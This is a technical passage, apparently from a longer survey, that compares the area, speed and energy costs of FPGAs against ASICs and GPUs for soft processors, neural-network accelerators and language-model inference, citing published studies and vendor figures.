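The chip therefore holds 166 cores, which use 20% of its logic. At 724 MHz and the 4.38 cycles per instruction measured on Quicksort, each core executes 165 million instructions a second, and together they execute 27 billion. If registers and data are packed more tightly, a core needs only four blocks. The chip can then hold 250 cores and execute 41 billion instructions a second, though 70% of its logic is still unused.

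Cutting the core down to one program gains little when the chip is filled with copies of it, because logic is not what limits their number. The general core uses 447 ALMs but needs no more memory blocks than the specialised one, because its instructions are narrower. The chip would still hold 166 general cores, which would use 53% of the logic and run at a somewhat lower clock speed than the specialised ones. Specialisation is more useful when the processor has to share the chip with other circuits, the case Langhammer and colleagues had in mind.

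Using the spare logic to keep each core busier would be better. If extra threads could let each of the 166 cores complete an instruction every cycle at the same clock speed, their total would rise to about 120 billion instructions per second. Each thread would then have only a small fraction of its core's 4 kilobytes of data memory.

According to the poster for *GRVI Phalanx*, Gray's 2017 array used 88% of the VU9P's larger memory blocks, 39% of its smaller ones and 12% of its DSP blocks. He left the remaining 6,000 DSP blocks and 1,300 small memory blocks for accelerators that users might add. An estimate of an FPGA's capacity based on lookup tables alone would miss both the memory limit and the unused DSP blocks.

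### Soft GPUs

The idle DSP blocks matter because they do most of an FPGA's fast arithmetic, and a simple processor is bad at keeping them busy. Langhammer and colleagues built a version of their core with one DSP block for floating-point numbers. It takes up 298 ALMs after specialisation and runs at 668 MHz. When it solved a set of four linear equations, only 133 of 1,815 cycles (about 7%) went to floating-point operations, which works out to 49 million a second. The other cycles went to address calculations, branches and NOPs.

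A soft GPU, like a hard one, spreads the overhead of instructions over many arithmetic units and switches between threads to keep those units busy during delays. *A Statically and Dynamically Scalable Soft GPGPU* (2024) describes eGPU, a soft GPU for Intel's Agilex FPGAs. One core uses 4,000 to 10,000 ALMs, 24 to 32 DSP blocks and 50 to 250 memory blocks, depending on its configuration. All versions run at 771 MHz, the limit of the DSP blocks. The design reaches that speed without manual placement because its pipeline stages match the physical layout of the chip.

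An eGPU core with 32 DSP blocks could perform at most 49 billion floating-point operations a second, assuming a multiplication and an addition in every block on every cycle. It needs a few hundred ALMs for each DSP block, about as many as the single core that solved the equations, so the gain has to come from keeping the blocks busy, which the peak rate does not measure. eGPU also needs a lot of memory. Copies of a version with 10,000 ALMs and 250 memory blocks would use up all the memory blocks on a chip like Agilex 5, which has 140 ALMs per memory block, while using only 29% of its logic.

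### Energy per instruction

The arrays' power figures allow a rough estimate of energy per instruction. Gray measured 31 to 40 watts on the 2017 array while all of its cores multiplied matrices. At the peak rate of 420 billion instructions per second, that is 74 to 95 picojoules per instruction. At 1.6 cycles per instruction, it would be about 120 to 150. The estimate for the 2016 array is 130 picojoules at its peak rate, on an older 20-nanometre FPGA and during a light test in which the cores only exchanged messages. The estimate for the 2019 array is 205, based on a software power estimate that Gray considered probably too high.

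These figures cover the memories, the network and leakage as well as the cores. No one seems to have measured the energy of a soft and a hard processor running the same program at the same node. The nearest figure for a hard processor is from Chinnery and Keutzer's ARM7 core, which achieves 11.06 MIPS per milliwatt at 130 nanometres, or 90 picojoules per instruction. So a 16-nanometre FPGA full of cores designed to be frugal uses about as much energy per instruction as a hard core roughly six process generations older.

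If each of those generations had cut the ARM7's energy by a third, the core would now need about 8 picojoules, roughly a tenth of what the FPGA uses at its peak rate. The one-third reduction is a guess, and the ARM7 figure probably leaves out most of the memory. But a factor of about ten is close to the factor of 14 that Kuon and Rose measured for dynamic power in soft logic, so careful design does not seem to have removed much of the energy penalty.

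## Neural-network accelerators built both ways

Soft processors leave most of an FPGA's multipliers idle, so their penalty is a poor guide for neural networks, which consist mainly of multiplication. Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz (2018), in *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure*, built neural-network accelerators from the same source code on an FPGA and as standard-cell ASICs. The ASIC versions were 2.8 to 6.3 times faster, and the FPGA versions took up 8.7 times as much area on average. Multiplying the two ratios for each design shows that the FPGA needs 22 to 52 times as much silicon for the same throughput. The average is 38 times, compared with Kuon and Rose's figure of 119 for soft logic.

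### Three accelerators and three networks

A neural network processes its input in layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum, so nearly all the work is multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Boutros and colleagues used three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all of which slide small grids of weights across an image. This operation, called convolution, makes up 92% of the operations in AlexNet and over 99% in the other two.

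The accelerators follow three published designs. None had public source code, so Boutros and colleagues wrote all three from scratch and added the circuits that each network needed:

- **ASU**, from Arizona State University, has a three-dimensional array of 3,136 multipliers, each with its own running total.
- **DLA**, Intel's Deep Learning Accelerator, passes data along a chain of 48 processing elements with 2,304 multipliers between them. It uses the Winograd transform, a mathematical shortcut that produces a 4 × 4 patch of outputs with 36 multiplications instead of 144 but needs extra additions.
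- **Chain-NN**, which researchers at Waseda University designed as an ASIC, has a single line of up to 2,904 multipliers and splits it into shorter chains to suit each layer.

All three multiply 16-bit data by 8-bit weights. The FPGA was the largest Arria 10, a 20-nanometre device from Altera, and most of the designs used nearly all of its DSP blocks. The custom-chip versions used 28-nanometre standard cells from STMicroelectronics. The table's last column is the area ratio multiplied by the delay ratio for unlimited memory bandwidth.

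| Design | Network | FPGA clock | Delay ratio, unlimited memory bandwidth | Delay ratio, 17 GB/s | Area ratio | Area × delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASU | VGG-16 | 266 MHz | 4.44 | 2.09 | 9.4 | 42 |
| ASU | AlexNet | 216 MHz | 4.63 | 1.25 | 11.0 | 51 |
| ASU | ResNet-50 | 258 MHz | 4.58 | 2.08 | 9.5 | 43 |
| DLA | VGG-16 | 339 MHz | 2.83 | 1.26 | 7.9 | 22 |
| DLA | AlexNet | 336 MHz | 2.91 | 1.15 | 8.5 | 25 |
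| DLA | ResNet-50 | 345 MHz | 2.82 | 1.50 | 7.9 | 22 |
| Chain-NN | VGG-16 | 186 MHz | 6.33 | 3.63 | 8.2 | 52 |
| Chain-NN | AlexNet | 197 MHz | 5.98 | 2.29 | 8.4 | 50 |
| Chain-NN | ResNet-50 | 188 MHz | 6.26 | 5.35 | 8.3 | 52 |
| Geometric mean | | | 4.31 | 2.01 | 8.7 | 38 |

The area ratio is about half the 18 that Kuon and Rose found for circuits with both kinds of hard block.

### Why hard multipliers do not close the area gap

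The convolution engine, the part that does the multiplying, is 13 to 31 times as large in the FPGA as in the ASIC. This gap is wider than the one for the whole accelerator, even though the FPGA's multipliers are in hard DSP blocks, because much of the engine lies outside those blocks. Measured by ASIC area, the DSP blocks hold 72% of the engine's logic in DLA but only 32% in ASU and 35% in Chain-NN.

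ASU needs a separate running total for each of the two multipliers in a DSP block, but the Arria 10's DSP block cannot keep two. The design therefore adds up its products in soft logic and leaves the DSP blocks' adders unused. Chain-NN also uses soft logic to choose each multiplier's inputs and collect the outputs. DLA does better because it adds products inside the DSP blocks, using the dedicated wires between them.

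By a rough calculation, about three-quarters of DLA's engine area on the FPGA goes to the 28% of the engine outside the DSP blocks. With Kuon and Rose's ratio of 35 for soft logic, that 28% contributes 0.28 × 35 = 9.8 to the engine's area ratio of 13. The remaining 3.2 comes from the 72% inside the DSP blocks, which gives that part a ratio of about 4.4. Using 35 and 4.4 for the same two parts of the other engines predicts overall ratios of 25 for ASU and 24 for Chain-NN, where Boutros and colleagues measured 20 and 29.

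The FPGA's hard multipliers also waste circuitry because they are larger than the accelerator needs, while the ASIC's are exactly the right size. Multiplying a 16-bit number by an 8-bit one takes 128 one-bit products, but the Arria 10's 18 × 19-bit multiplier has circuits for 342.

Memory brings the overall area ratio down to 8.7, because the buffers for data and weights are only 3 to 5 times as large in the FPGA and make up a much larger share of the ASIC than of the FPGA. For example, if a convolution engine's area ratio were 20 and the whole accelerator's were 9.4, an engine that filled 60% of the FPGA version would fill only 28% of the ASIC. The buffers take more area in the FPGA because each memory block has programmable routing around it and comes in one size, which a design may only partly fill.

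The area gap is widest for arithmetic built in soft logic. DLA's Winograd circuits, which consist largely of adders with many inputs, are 26 to 28 times as large on the FPGA as in the ASIC. They take up 29% to 33% of DLA's area on the FPGA, almost as much as the convolution engine. AlexNet needs a normalisation step, which rescales each value according to its neighbours. In ASU, the circuit for this step has an area ratio of 32 and takes up 22% of the FPGA version's area, which helps explain why ASU running AlexNet has the highest area ratio in the table.

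### Clock speed and memory bandwidth

With unlimited memory bandwidth, both versions of a design take the same number of cycles, so the delay ratio is the ratio of their clock speeds. Multiplying that ratio by each design's FPGA clock speed gives ASIC clock speeds of about 960 to 1,180 MHz. The FPGA versions range from 186 to 345 MHz, so most of the variation in the speed gap comes from how well each design suits the FPGA.

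DLA suits the FPGA best of the three designs because each processing element passes its data to the next, which keeps the wires short. Chain-NN stores its weights in soft logic and uses 74% to 77% of what the FPGA has, which lengthens its slowest signal paths. It also sends each input to many places and needs large multiplexers to select results. These features matter much less in an ASIC's standard cells. Chain-NN is the slowest of the three on the FPGA, but its ASIC version has a faster clock than DLA's.

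Slow external memory narrows the gap, as it does for processors. The clearest case is AlexNet on DLA. The network's roughly 61 million one-byte weights take 3.6 milliseconds to load at 17 gigabytes a second. The FPGA takes 4.5 milliseconds per image, so 0.9 milliseconds of computation does not overlap with loading. An ASIC with a clock 2.9 times faster cuts that to 0.3 milliseconds, but loading still takes 3.6, so the ASIC is only 1.15 times as fast overall.

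That small gap depends on processing one image at a time. When DLA processes 96 images together, it can reuse each weight, and its AlexNet throughput on the FPGA rises by a factor of 4.2. The ASIC would then regain most of its advantage. Chain-NN gains little from slow memory on ResNet-50 because loading is a small part of its total time. It spends most of its cycles filling and emptying its chains, and takes 143.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 10.5 for DLA.

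Boutros and colleagues consider the ratios for unlimited bandwidth more important, since a designer can add memory channels or use faster memory. Owners of existing FPGA cards usually cannot change the memory, so the lower ratios may be closer to what they would see.

### Choices that move the ratios

Most of the study's choices favour the FPGA. The Arria 10 is one manufacturing generation ahead of the ASIC, which lowers the delay ratio. If gates became 23% faster in that step, as Intel's did between 65 and 45 nanometres, the average delay ratio would be 5.3 instead of 4.3 with both chips on the same node, and the FPGA would need 46 times as much silicon as the ASIC for equal throughput, instead of 38. Boutros and colleagues also compared the FPGA's fastest speed grade with a worst-case ASIC, a comparison that Kuon and Rose thought favoured the FPGA too much.

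Boutros and colleagues estimated the FPGA's area at 28 nanometres, so the node difference does not distort the area ratio in the same way. They counted each memory block in use as the area of 40 ALMs and each DSP block as the area of 33. To estimate the area of an ALM, they divided the 65-nanometre figure published by Wong and colleagues by (65/28)², or 5.4. Real circuits often shrink less than this, which would make the FPGA's true area larger. If area had only halved at each of the two steps from 65 to 28 nanometres, the average ratio would be about 12.

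Some evidence suggests that the error is smaller than that. For *Embracing Diversity* (2018), Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz designed a DSP block at 28 nanometres with a quarter of the multipliers in the 65-nanometre original. They expected the original, after ideal scaling, to be a little over 4 times as large as the new block, which also lacked the circuits that bypass manufacturing defects. It was 4.9 times as large, so ideal scaling does not seem to have understated the original's size.

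The ASIC figures also needed correcting. Placing and routing all nine full-size designs would have taken too much computing time, so Boutros and colleagues only synthesised them, which ignores most of the effect of real wires. To estimate that effect, they placed and routed versions an eighth to a quarter of the size. These reached 0.65 to 0.74 of the synthesised clock speed and needed 5% to 11% more area. Applying those factors to the full-size ASICs lowered the delay ratios, which would otherwise have been 3.8 to 8.7. A full-size chip has longer wires and might lose more speed, so any remaining error probably makes the ASIC look too fast. The factors were consistent across the sizes they tried, which suggests that the error is small.

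The biggest omission is a redesign of the accelerators for the ASIC. The ASIC versions kept the structure and number of multipliers of the FPGA versions, which was the right choice for isolating the effect of programmability, but a company making an AI chip would design it from scratch. Boutros and colleagues note that Google's first Tensor Processing Unit has almost 17 times as many multiply-and-add units as Microsoft's Catapult accelerator, which used Stratix V FPGAs, and runs at 3.5 times the clock speed. Its peak rate is therefore about 60 times as high, though the two chips differ in size and number format. The penalty for using an FPGA instead of a purpose-built AI chip should therefore be above 38.

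### Energy and later designs

Boutros and colleagues did not measure power. *Low-Power Spiking Neural Network Acceleration with Differential Time Representation* (2026) compares it for networks whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. On the SHD speech dataset, the FPGA version drew 3.325 watts and the ASIC 0.245. The ASIC was also faster, and across several datasets the FPGA used 27 to 37 times as much energy per result. That is about twice Kuon and Rose's ratio of 14 for dynamic power in soft logic. The energy figure is rough, though, because the ASIC exists only as a design in a predictive library, which models a manufacturing process for research.

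*Syn2Logic* (2026) gives a much smaller speed gap. Its software generates a circuit that simulates the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The circuit runs at 56 MHz on an Agilex 7 FPGA and at 127 MHz as an ASIC in a predictive 7-nanometre library, a ratio of 2.3. The ASIC figure comes from synthesis alone, and the corrections that Boutros and colleagues used would lower it to between 82 and 94 MHz and the ratio to about 1.6. Both clock speeds are so low for their technologies that the generated circuit, rather than the chip, probably limits them.

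### Low-precision multipliers

The simplest change to FPGAs that Boutros and colleagues proposed was adding more DSP blocks. These ran out first in most of their designs, but they take up only about 5% of the core area even in FPGAs designed for signal processing. They also wanted DSP blocks that could keep two running totals and multiply short numbers without wasting most of the circuit. They suggested reconsidering the sizes of memory blocks, because joining many 20-kilobit blocks into one deep buffer slowed the clock, as did building many small buffers from soft logic.

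*Embracing Diversity* tested the idea about short numbers by redesigning the DSP block of the Arria 10 FPGA. The original block can do one 27-bit multiplication or two 18-bit ones. The redesigned block can also do four 9-bit or eight 4-bit multiplications through the same input and output pins. It is 12% larger, which adds only 0.6% to the core area of the FPGA.

They could not manufacture the new block, so they compiled accelerators for a real Arria 10 and attached the extra signals to its existing DSP blocks, so that the software had to route them as it would on the modified chip. Average throughput rose by a factor of 1.32 for 8-bit accelerators and 1.6 for 4-bit ones. These gains are smaller than the increase in multipliers because the original FPGA can build extra multipliers in soft logic, where a 4-bit multiplier takes only 11 ALMs. If other circuits need the soft logic, the factors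 are 1.62 and 2.97. For an accelerator of the same size, the new block reduced the area in use by 15% at 8 bits and 30% at 4 bits.

One version of the block reused more of its existing multipliers, while another added four small ones. Synthesis ranked the first as smaller, but after placement and routing it was 18% larger than the original block, while the second was only 9% larger because it was easier to wire. Synthesis can therefore rank two designs by size in the wrong order, which is a good reason for the corrections to the ASIC figures in the earlier study.

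Manufacturers have since made similar changes. According to Intel, the Arria 10 and Stratix 10 have no 9-bit mode, but each DSP block does four 9-bit multiplications in the Agilex 7 and six in the Agilex 5.

But number formats keep changing. *Jack of All Scales* (Mekhemer, Elsousy and colleagues, 2026) studied MXFP, a family of 4-, 6- and 8-bit floating-point formats in which groups of numbers share a scale factor. The Agilex 5's densest arithmetic mode supports the 4-bit format and one of the two 6-bit formats, but not the others. An FPGA can compute in an unsupported format, but only with less efficient circuits. A modified arithmetic block that supports all the MXFP formats would be 36% larger, an increase equal to 1.8% of the die, and would raise matrix-multiplication throughput 4.2 times on average.

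### Changes to logic and memory

Other researchers have tried to improve soft logic and memory blocks. *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture for Deep Learning* (Boutros, Arora and Betz, 2024) collects the results below, each compared with an FPGA without that change.

| Change | Extra die area | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two short adder chains in each logic element | 3% | Matrix multiplication 1.5 times denser and 10% faster |
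| A 9-bit multiplier in each group of logic elements | 15% | 2.4 times denser and 17% faster |
| CCB, a memory block that computes | 1.8% | 1.25 to 3 times the performance |
| CoMeFa, a more robust version | 3.8% | 2.5 times |
| BRAMAC, with a small second memory for computing | 3.4–6.8% | 1.3 to 2 times |

The changes to logic elements come from *FPGA Logic Block Architectures for Efficient Deep Learning Inference* (Eldafrawy, Boutros and colleagues, 2020). A multiplication in soft logic combines every pair of bits with an AND gate, then adds up the results. Each AND uses a four-input table for a two-input function, and in the later additions many tables only pass a signal to the adder behind them. Splitting the tables further lets them feed twice as many adders. *Double Duty* (2025) instead lets signals bypass the tables, so a logic element can use its tables and adders for different jobs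 at once.

The memory designs take advantage of the fact that a row of a memory block holds more data than the block can output at once. A 20-kilobit block has 160-bit rows but only 40 output bits. CoMeFa puts a one-bit adder on every column, so the block can add 160 pairs of numbers in parallel, one bit per cycle. Adding two 4-bit numbers takes five cycles, including one to store the last carry. Multiplication is much slower, and its cycle count grows with the square of the number of bits. The data must also lie in columns instead of rows, and rearranging it during a computation takes a lot of soft logic. BRAMAC avoids that rearrangement and needs fewer cycles, but supports only certain number formats.

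Hu, Sunketa and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting FPGA Performance with Direct BRAM-DSP Paths*, proposed a less drastic change, adding fixed wires from memory blocks to nearby DSP blocks. In simulation, this raised the clock by up to 25% and cut total wire length by up to 49% on ordinary neural-network layers. The clock rose because the software could place the rest of the design more tightly; the link between memory and multiplier was never the slowest path. Attention, the central operation in language models, ran no faster because its slowest path went through other arithmetic in soft logic. Hu and colleagues assumed that the new wires took no area, so how much they would need is still uncertain.

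### Blocks for whole matrix operations

A more radical option is to put an entire small matrix multiplier into a hard block. Arora, Ghosh and colleagues replaced part of the soft logic with such blocks, each of which contains 16 processing elements and is 4.4 times the size of a DSP block. According to a survey by Boutros and colleagues, this raised the clock frequency by 65% on average across nine neural-network designs. Circuits that could not use the blocks had to spread out around them. Their clock frequencies fell by 0.5% to 2.5%, and they needed 2% to 8% more wire, depending on how much of the chip the blocks occupied.

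*Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning* (Taka, 2026) extended the idea to sparse networks, in which many weights are zero. Its blocks skip zeros that follow a regular pattern, such as two in every four weights. They ran up to 3.52 times faster than similar blocks that don't skip zeros, and took up to 13.3% more area. Compared with ordinary soft logic and DSP blocks, they reached up to 5 times the clock speed and took up to 10.9 times less area.

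Gains of that size approach the whole penalty that Boutros and colleagues measured in 2018, but they apply only to matrix multiplication in the formats and patterns that the block supports. An ASIC can also skip zeros and use shorter numbers. None of these later studies rebuilt the ASIC version with the same improvements, so one cannot simply divide the ratio of 38 by their gains.

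## Shipped devices with hardened AI arithmetic

FPGA makers sell chips that do most of their AI arithmetic in fixed circuits. Intel, which then owned Altera, replaced the usual DSP blocks in its Stratix 10 NX with blocks for multiplying matrices. AMD placed a grid of AI engines next to the reconfigurable logic on some of its Versal chips. In 8-bit arithmetic, the Stratix 10 NX has about the same peak rate as NVIDIA's T4, a GPU of its generation. AMD's VC1902 has about a fifth of the peak rate of a much larger GPU made at the same node. These gaps are small mainly because the arithmetic is done in fixed circuits. The AI engines supply about 95% of the VC1902's 8-bit peak, and its owner can program them but cannot change their circuits.

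### Tensor blocks inside the soft logic

The tensor block of the Stratix 10 NX does thirty 8-bit multiplications per clock cycle. *Beyond Peak Performance* (Boutros, Nurvitadhi and colleagues, 2020) explains how Intel fitted so many into a block with the same number of input and output ports as the DSP block it replaced. Thirty multiplications need sixty numbers, but the block can take in only ten new ones per cycle from the soft logic, so it keeps thirty in registers and reuses them. In each cycle, the ten incoming numbers go to three dot-product units at once, and each unit multiplies them by its own ten stored numbers and adds up the products. Meanwhile, the next thirty numbers load into a second set of registers over three cycles, through dedicated wires from the block above. Running totals also pass from block to block down the column, so a long sum doesn't have to use the programmable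 routing.

The device has 3,960 of these blocks. At 600 MHz, they could perform 3,960 × 30 × 2 × 600 million operations a second, or 143 TOPS, counting multiplications and additions separately.

Users still build everything outside the blocks from soft logic, including buffers, control circuits and the paths between blocks. Intel's *Real Performance of FPGAs Tops GPUs in the Race to Accelerate AI* presents this as an advantage over a GPU, whose tensor cores read their inputs from the memory system and write the results back. On the FPGA, wires can carry a result straight to the next block. Inside each block, users can only choose a mode, such as 4-bit integers, 8-bit integers or one of several floating-point formats. Intel also dropped the DSP modes for signal filters. Altera's newer Agilex 5 is less specialised, because its DSP blocks gained dot-product modes and kept various ordinary ones.

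### AI engines beside the soft logic

An AI engine is a complete small processor. AMD's *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2026) describes it as a 32-bit scalar RISC processor with vector units, data memory and interconnect, which users program in C and C++. The VC1902 has 400 of them in 8 rows of 50. According to Taka, each can execute up to seven instructions and do 128 multiply-and-add operations on 8-bit numbers per cycle. Each engine has 16 kilobytes of program memory and 32 kilobytes of data memory.

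An engine can read its neighbours' data memory directly, which gives it access to 128 kilobytes in all. Data for a more distant engine travels through switches, which takes longer and needs extra buffers. Only 39 of the 50 columns connect to the soft logic, so moving data in and out of the array is one of the main difficulties in programming it.

In Taka's program for matrix multiplication, buffers in the soft logic hold the matrices. The switches broadcast each block of input to several engines, and each engine multiplies a 32 × 128 block by a 128 × 32 one. Four engines then pass their partial results to a fifth, which adds them and sends a single block to the soft logic, where adders complete the sum. In the fastest version, 312 engines multiply and 78 add. The soft logic serves mostly as a memory system for the engines. The chip's owner can redesign that memory system, but can't change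 the instruction set or number formats of AMD's engines.

### Peak rates and memory bandwidth

The table compares four such devices with an A100, NVIDIA's 7-nanometre data-centre GPU, and with the neural processing unit (NPU) in AMD's recent Ryzen AI chips for PCs. The Versal devices' peak figures come from AMD's *Versal AI Core Product Selection Guide* (2022) and its product page for the *Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2*. The 2VE3858's bandwidth comes from an AMD presentation (2024). Taka lists the other figures for the VC1902, the Stratix and the NPU. The A100's bandwidth and power come from *FlexLLM* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026).

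| Device | Fixed AI arithmetic | Node | Peak TOPS, 8-bit integers | Peak TOPS, other formats | Memory bandwidth | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratix 10 NX 2100 | 3,960 tensor blocks | 14 nm | 143 | 143 (block floating point) | 512 GB/s | 125 W |
| Versal VC1902 | 400 AI engines | 7 nm | 133 | – | 102 GB/s | 165 W |
| Versal VC2802 | 304 AI engines, second generation | 7 nm | 202 | 405 (8-bit × 4-bit) | – | – |
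| Versal 2VE3858 | 144 AI engines, third generation | – | 184 | 369 (6-bit MX6) | up to 170 GB/s | – |
| Ryzen AI NPU (XDNA2) | 32 AI engines, no soft logic | – | 50 | – | – | – |
| NVIDIA A100 80GB | GPU tensor cores | 7 nm | 624 | 312 (16-bit floating point) | 1,935 GB/s | 300 W |

(Zhang and colleagues label the A100's 312 as a 32-bit rate, but it is NVIDIA's figure for 16-bit numbers. The 8-bit rate is twice that.)

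The A100 has 4.7 times the peak throughput of the VC1902 and 2.6 times the peak throughput per watt. A rough comparison of transistor counts gives a similar result. AMD's 2VE3858 has 36 billion transistors and the A100 has 54 billion, so the 2VE3858 uses about 2.3 times as many per TOPS. Some of the 2VE3858's transistors are in CPUs, a small GPU and video circuits, which a pure AI chip would not need. NVIDIA's newer data-centre GPUs are several times faster than the A100, so none of these FPGAs is close to the speed of a current AI accelerator.

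The devices differ more in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed. To keep its engines busy, the VC1902 must perform about 1,300 operations on every byte it reads from external memory, compared with about 320 for the A100 and 280 for the Stratix. A language model writing text for one user performs far fewer, because it has to read all its weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word). With 7 billion one-byte weights, memory bandwidth would limit the VC1902 to 15 tokens a second, which would use only 0.2 of its 133 TOPS. The A100's limit would be about 276 tokens a second.

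### Share of the peak reached

Taka optimised 8-bit integer matrix multiplication for both designs and reached 77 TOPS on the VC1902 and 68 TOPS on the Stratix. These are 60% of the AI engines' peak at the 1.25 GHz he used and 48% of the tensor blocks' peak. He simulated both throughputs with the matrices already on the chip and estimated power with the manufacturers' software.

On the Stratix, most of the shortfall comes from the clock, which reached 349 MHz instead of 600 because the tensor blocks have to run at the speed of the surrounding soft logic. The design also used only 87% of the blocks, and one block in each chain of 18 only loaded data. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.58 × 0.87 × 0.94 ≈ 48%, almost exactly the reported share.

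The AI engines run on their own clock, so when Taka slowed the VC1902's soft logic from 290 to 250 MHz, throughput fell by less than 1.5%. Only 78% of the engines multiply, and they run at 95% efficiency, so total throughput is 74% of peak. Most of the remaining loss probably comes from stalls when engines compete for the same memory. An earlier program, CHARM, used fewer than half of the engines because the switches became congested, and its throughput was less than half of Taka's at the same clock speed.

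By these estimates, the Stratix is more efficient despite its older node, with up to 1.35 TOPS per watt compared with 0.94 for the VC1902. Figures in product literature can be much higher. A survey, *Real Time FPGA Based Transformers & VLMs for Vision Tasks* (2025), lists the newest Versal AI Edge chips at 12 to 15 TOPS per watt, at least 12 times Taka's estimate for the VC1902. A newer design might explain part of the difference, but a figure that high probably leaves out the power used by much of the chip or counts operations the chip skips.

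Second-generation AI engines come closer to their peak. *AIE4ML* (2025) reports 82.2% of peak for 8-bit matrix multiplication across the whole array, including rearranging data on the chip. In Taka's tests on a mini PC, the NPU reached 38 of its 50 TOPS with the matrices in ordinary main memory. *AI Micro benchmarking on Achronix Speedster7t FPGA*, a vendor paper, reports 36.4 TOPS for a third manufacturer's chip, which is roughly 60% of its advertised rate and about the same fraction as the VC1902 achieves.

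Peak ratings that assume sparse networks are more doubtful. AMD rates the 2VE3858 at 369 TOPS, twice its ordinary figure, if half the weights are zero and the engines can skip them. When Taka simulated AMD's own optimised code on a second-generation engine, skipping zeros made multiplication only 13% faster with 8-bit integers, because the engine could not load data quickly enough. The third generation may do better.

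### Small networks on the Stratix 10 NX

The most striking result in favour of an FPGA comes from Boutros, Nurvitadhi and colleagues, five of whom worked at Intel. They compared the Stratix 10 NX FPGA with two 12-nanometre NVIDIA GPUs on simple layered networks and on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. The FPGA computed with 8-bit integers. With batches of six inputs, it was on average 24 times faster than the T4 and 12 times faster than the larger V100. With batches of 32, its advantage fell to 5 times over the T4 and 2 times over the V100. These figures don't account for energy use.

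The T4's peak is 130 TOPS, so the FPGA's lead came from using a larger share of its peak. The FPGA ran a soft processor modelled on Microsoft's Brainwave, which keeps all of a network's weights in on-chip memory, so it never waits for external memory. A GPU needs many inputs at once to fill its arithmetic units, but the steps of a recurrent network must run one after another.

Such networks made up much of the AI work in data centres in 2017, but today's language models are far too large for the method. The Stratix 10 NX has 16.75 megabytes of on-chip memory, enough for a recurrent network with eight 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrices, which takes about 8 megabytes. A small language model with a billion one-byte weights would need 60 such chips.

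### AMD's ready-made software and Google's TPUs

Most users will not spend months designing an accelerator, so it matters how an FPGA performs with the manufacturer's tools. *Out-of-the-Box Performance of FPGAs for ML Workloads Using Vitis AI* (Athur, Pawar and Arora, 2025) tests AMD's Vitis AI, which runs neural networks on a ready-made soft processor. It compares two FPGA boards without AI engines with Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which are fixed AI chips, on seven image networks, including VGG16, ResNet-50 and MobileNet.

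| | Small devices | Data-centre devices |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA board | KV260, 8-bit integers | U55C, 8-bit integers |
| TPU | Edge TPU, 8-bit integers | TPU v3, 16-bit floating point |
| Images per batch | 1 | 3 |
| Average speed | FPGA 5.2 times faster | TPU 1.37 times faster |
| FPGA power | Measured for the module | Measured for the board |
| TPU power | Could not be measured | Could not be measured |

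Both results are poor measures of what the chips can do. The Edge TPU is a low-power part with little memory for larger networks, and it was faster than the FPGA on MobileNet, a network designed for small devices. In the data-centre test, Athur and colleagues used only one of the TPU card's eight cores. If all eight had worked on separate images, the card would have been about 11 times as fast as the FPGA. They also had to use batches of three, the only size AMD's soft processor supports on that board. Both devices stayed below 35% of their peak, but the TPU reached 55% on ResNet-50 with a batch of 512.

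The ready-made soft processor also wastes much of the FPGA. Other engineers' hand-written accelerators did 1.6 to 17 times as many operations per watt as the U55C on the same networks, after adjustment for process node. Athur and colleagues estimate that writing such an accelerator takes five to six months, while getting Vitis AI running takes three to four weeks and getting a TPU running takes three to four days.

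AMD's Vitis AI software can run transformers, the networks behind language models, only on FPGAs with AI engines, which are fixed processors. Buyers who don't rely on AMD's software have to build a custom accelerator to run a language model on an AMD FPGA.

### Language models

Several groups have built such accelerators, and some of their results look very good for FPGAs. Zhang and colleagues ran Llama-3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, on AMD's U280 board. *Cruella* (2026) describes tests of several small models with weights in the 4-bit MXFP format. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) presents a model designed for sparse, low-energy hardware. A survey, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), reports results for an earlier accelerator, FlightLLM. These tests generate text for one request at a time (a batch size of one).

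| Test | Model | Hardware | Number format, FPGA / GPU | Speed | GPU's energy per token, FPGA = 1 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.2 1B | U280 / A100 | 4-bit, with 8-bit attention / 16-bit | FPGA 1.64 times faster | 3.14 | Sampled on both boards |
| *Cruella* | Llama-3.2 1B and others | FPGA board with 460 GB/s / A40 | 4-bit weights / – | GPU about 2.7 times faster | 1.75 | Whole card |
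| FlightLLM | LLaMA-2 7B | U280 / V100S | Mixed / – | – | 6.0 | – |
| *SymbolicLight V2* | Own model | U50C / RTX 5090 | – / 32-bit | FPGA 1.28 times faster | 7.4 | Estimated from average power |

The comparison by Zhang and colleagues favors the FPGA, because the FPGA read 4-bit weights while the GPU read 16-bit ones, which take four times the bandwidth. The smaller weights also made the model worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity from 8.9 to 12.7. When they gave the A100 4-bit weights too, the U280 used less energy only when the output was long. Even then, the A100 used just 13% of its memory bandwidth on average, so better software might make it much faster. *SymbolicLight V2* has a similar bias, because it ran the RTX 5090 in 32-bit arithmetic, which few people would use for a language model on that GPU.

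*Cruella* reports less favorable results for the FPGA. The GPU was faster but drew 4.7 times as much power, so the FPGA used less energy. Its energy advantage fell from 1.75 times to 1.18 times as the text grew from 512 to 16,000 tokens.

All of these tests also favour the FPGA because they run one request at a time. A GPU in a data centre usually serves many requests together and reuses each weight across them, as Intel's DLA did with its batches of images. An FPGA can do the same only until its arithmetic units are fully used, and it has much less arithmetic capacity than a GPU.

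The shortage already shows when a model reads its prompt, since it can process all the tokens at once. In *SymbolicLight V2*, the FPGA took 425 milliseconds to read 256 tokens, which it processed in sequence, and the GPU took 3.25 milliseconds. The A100 was also clearly faster than the U280 for long prompts with short answers. Training also depends mainly on arithmetic, so the FPGA would probably do much worse at training than its generation speeds suggest.

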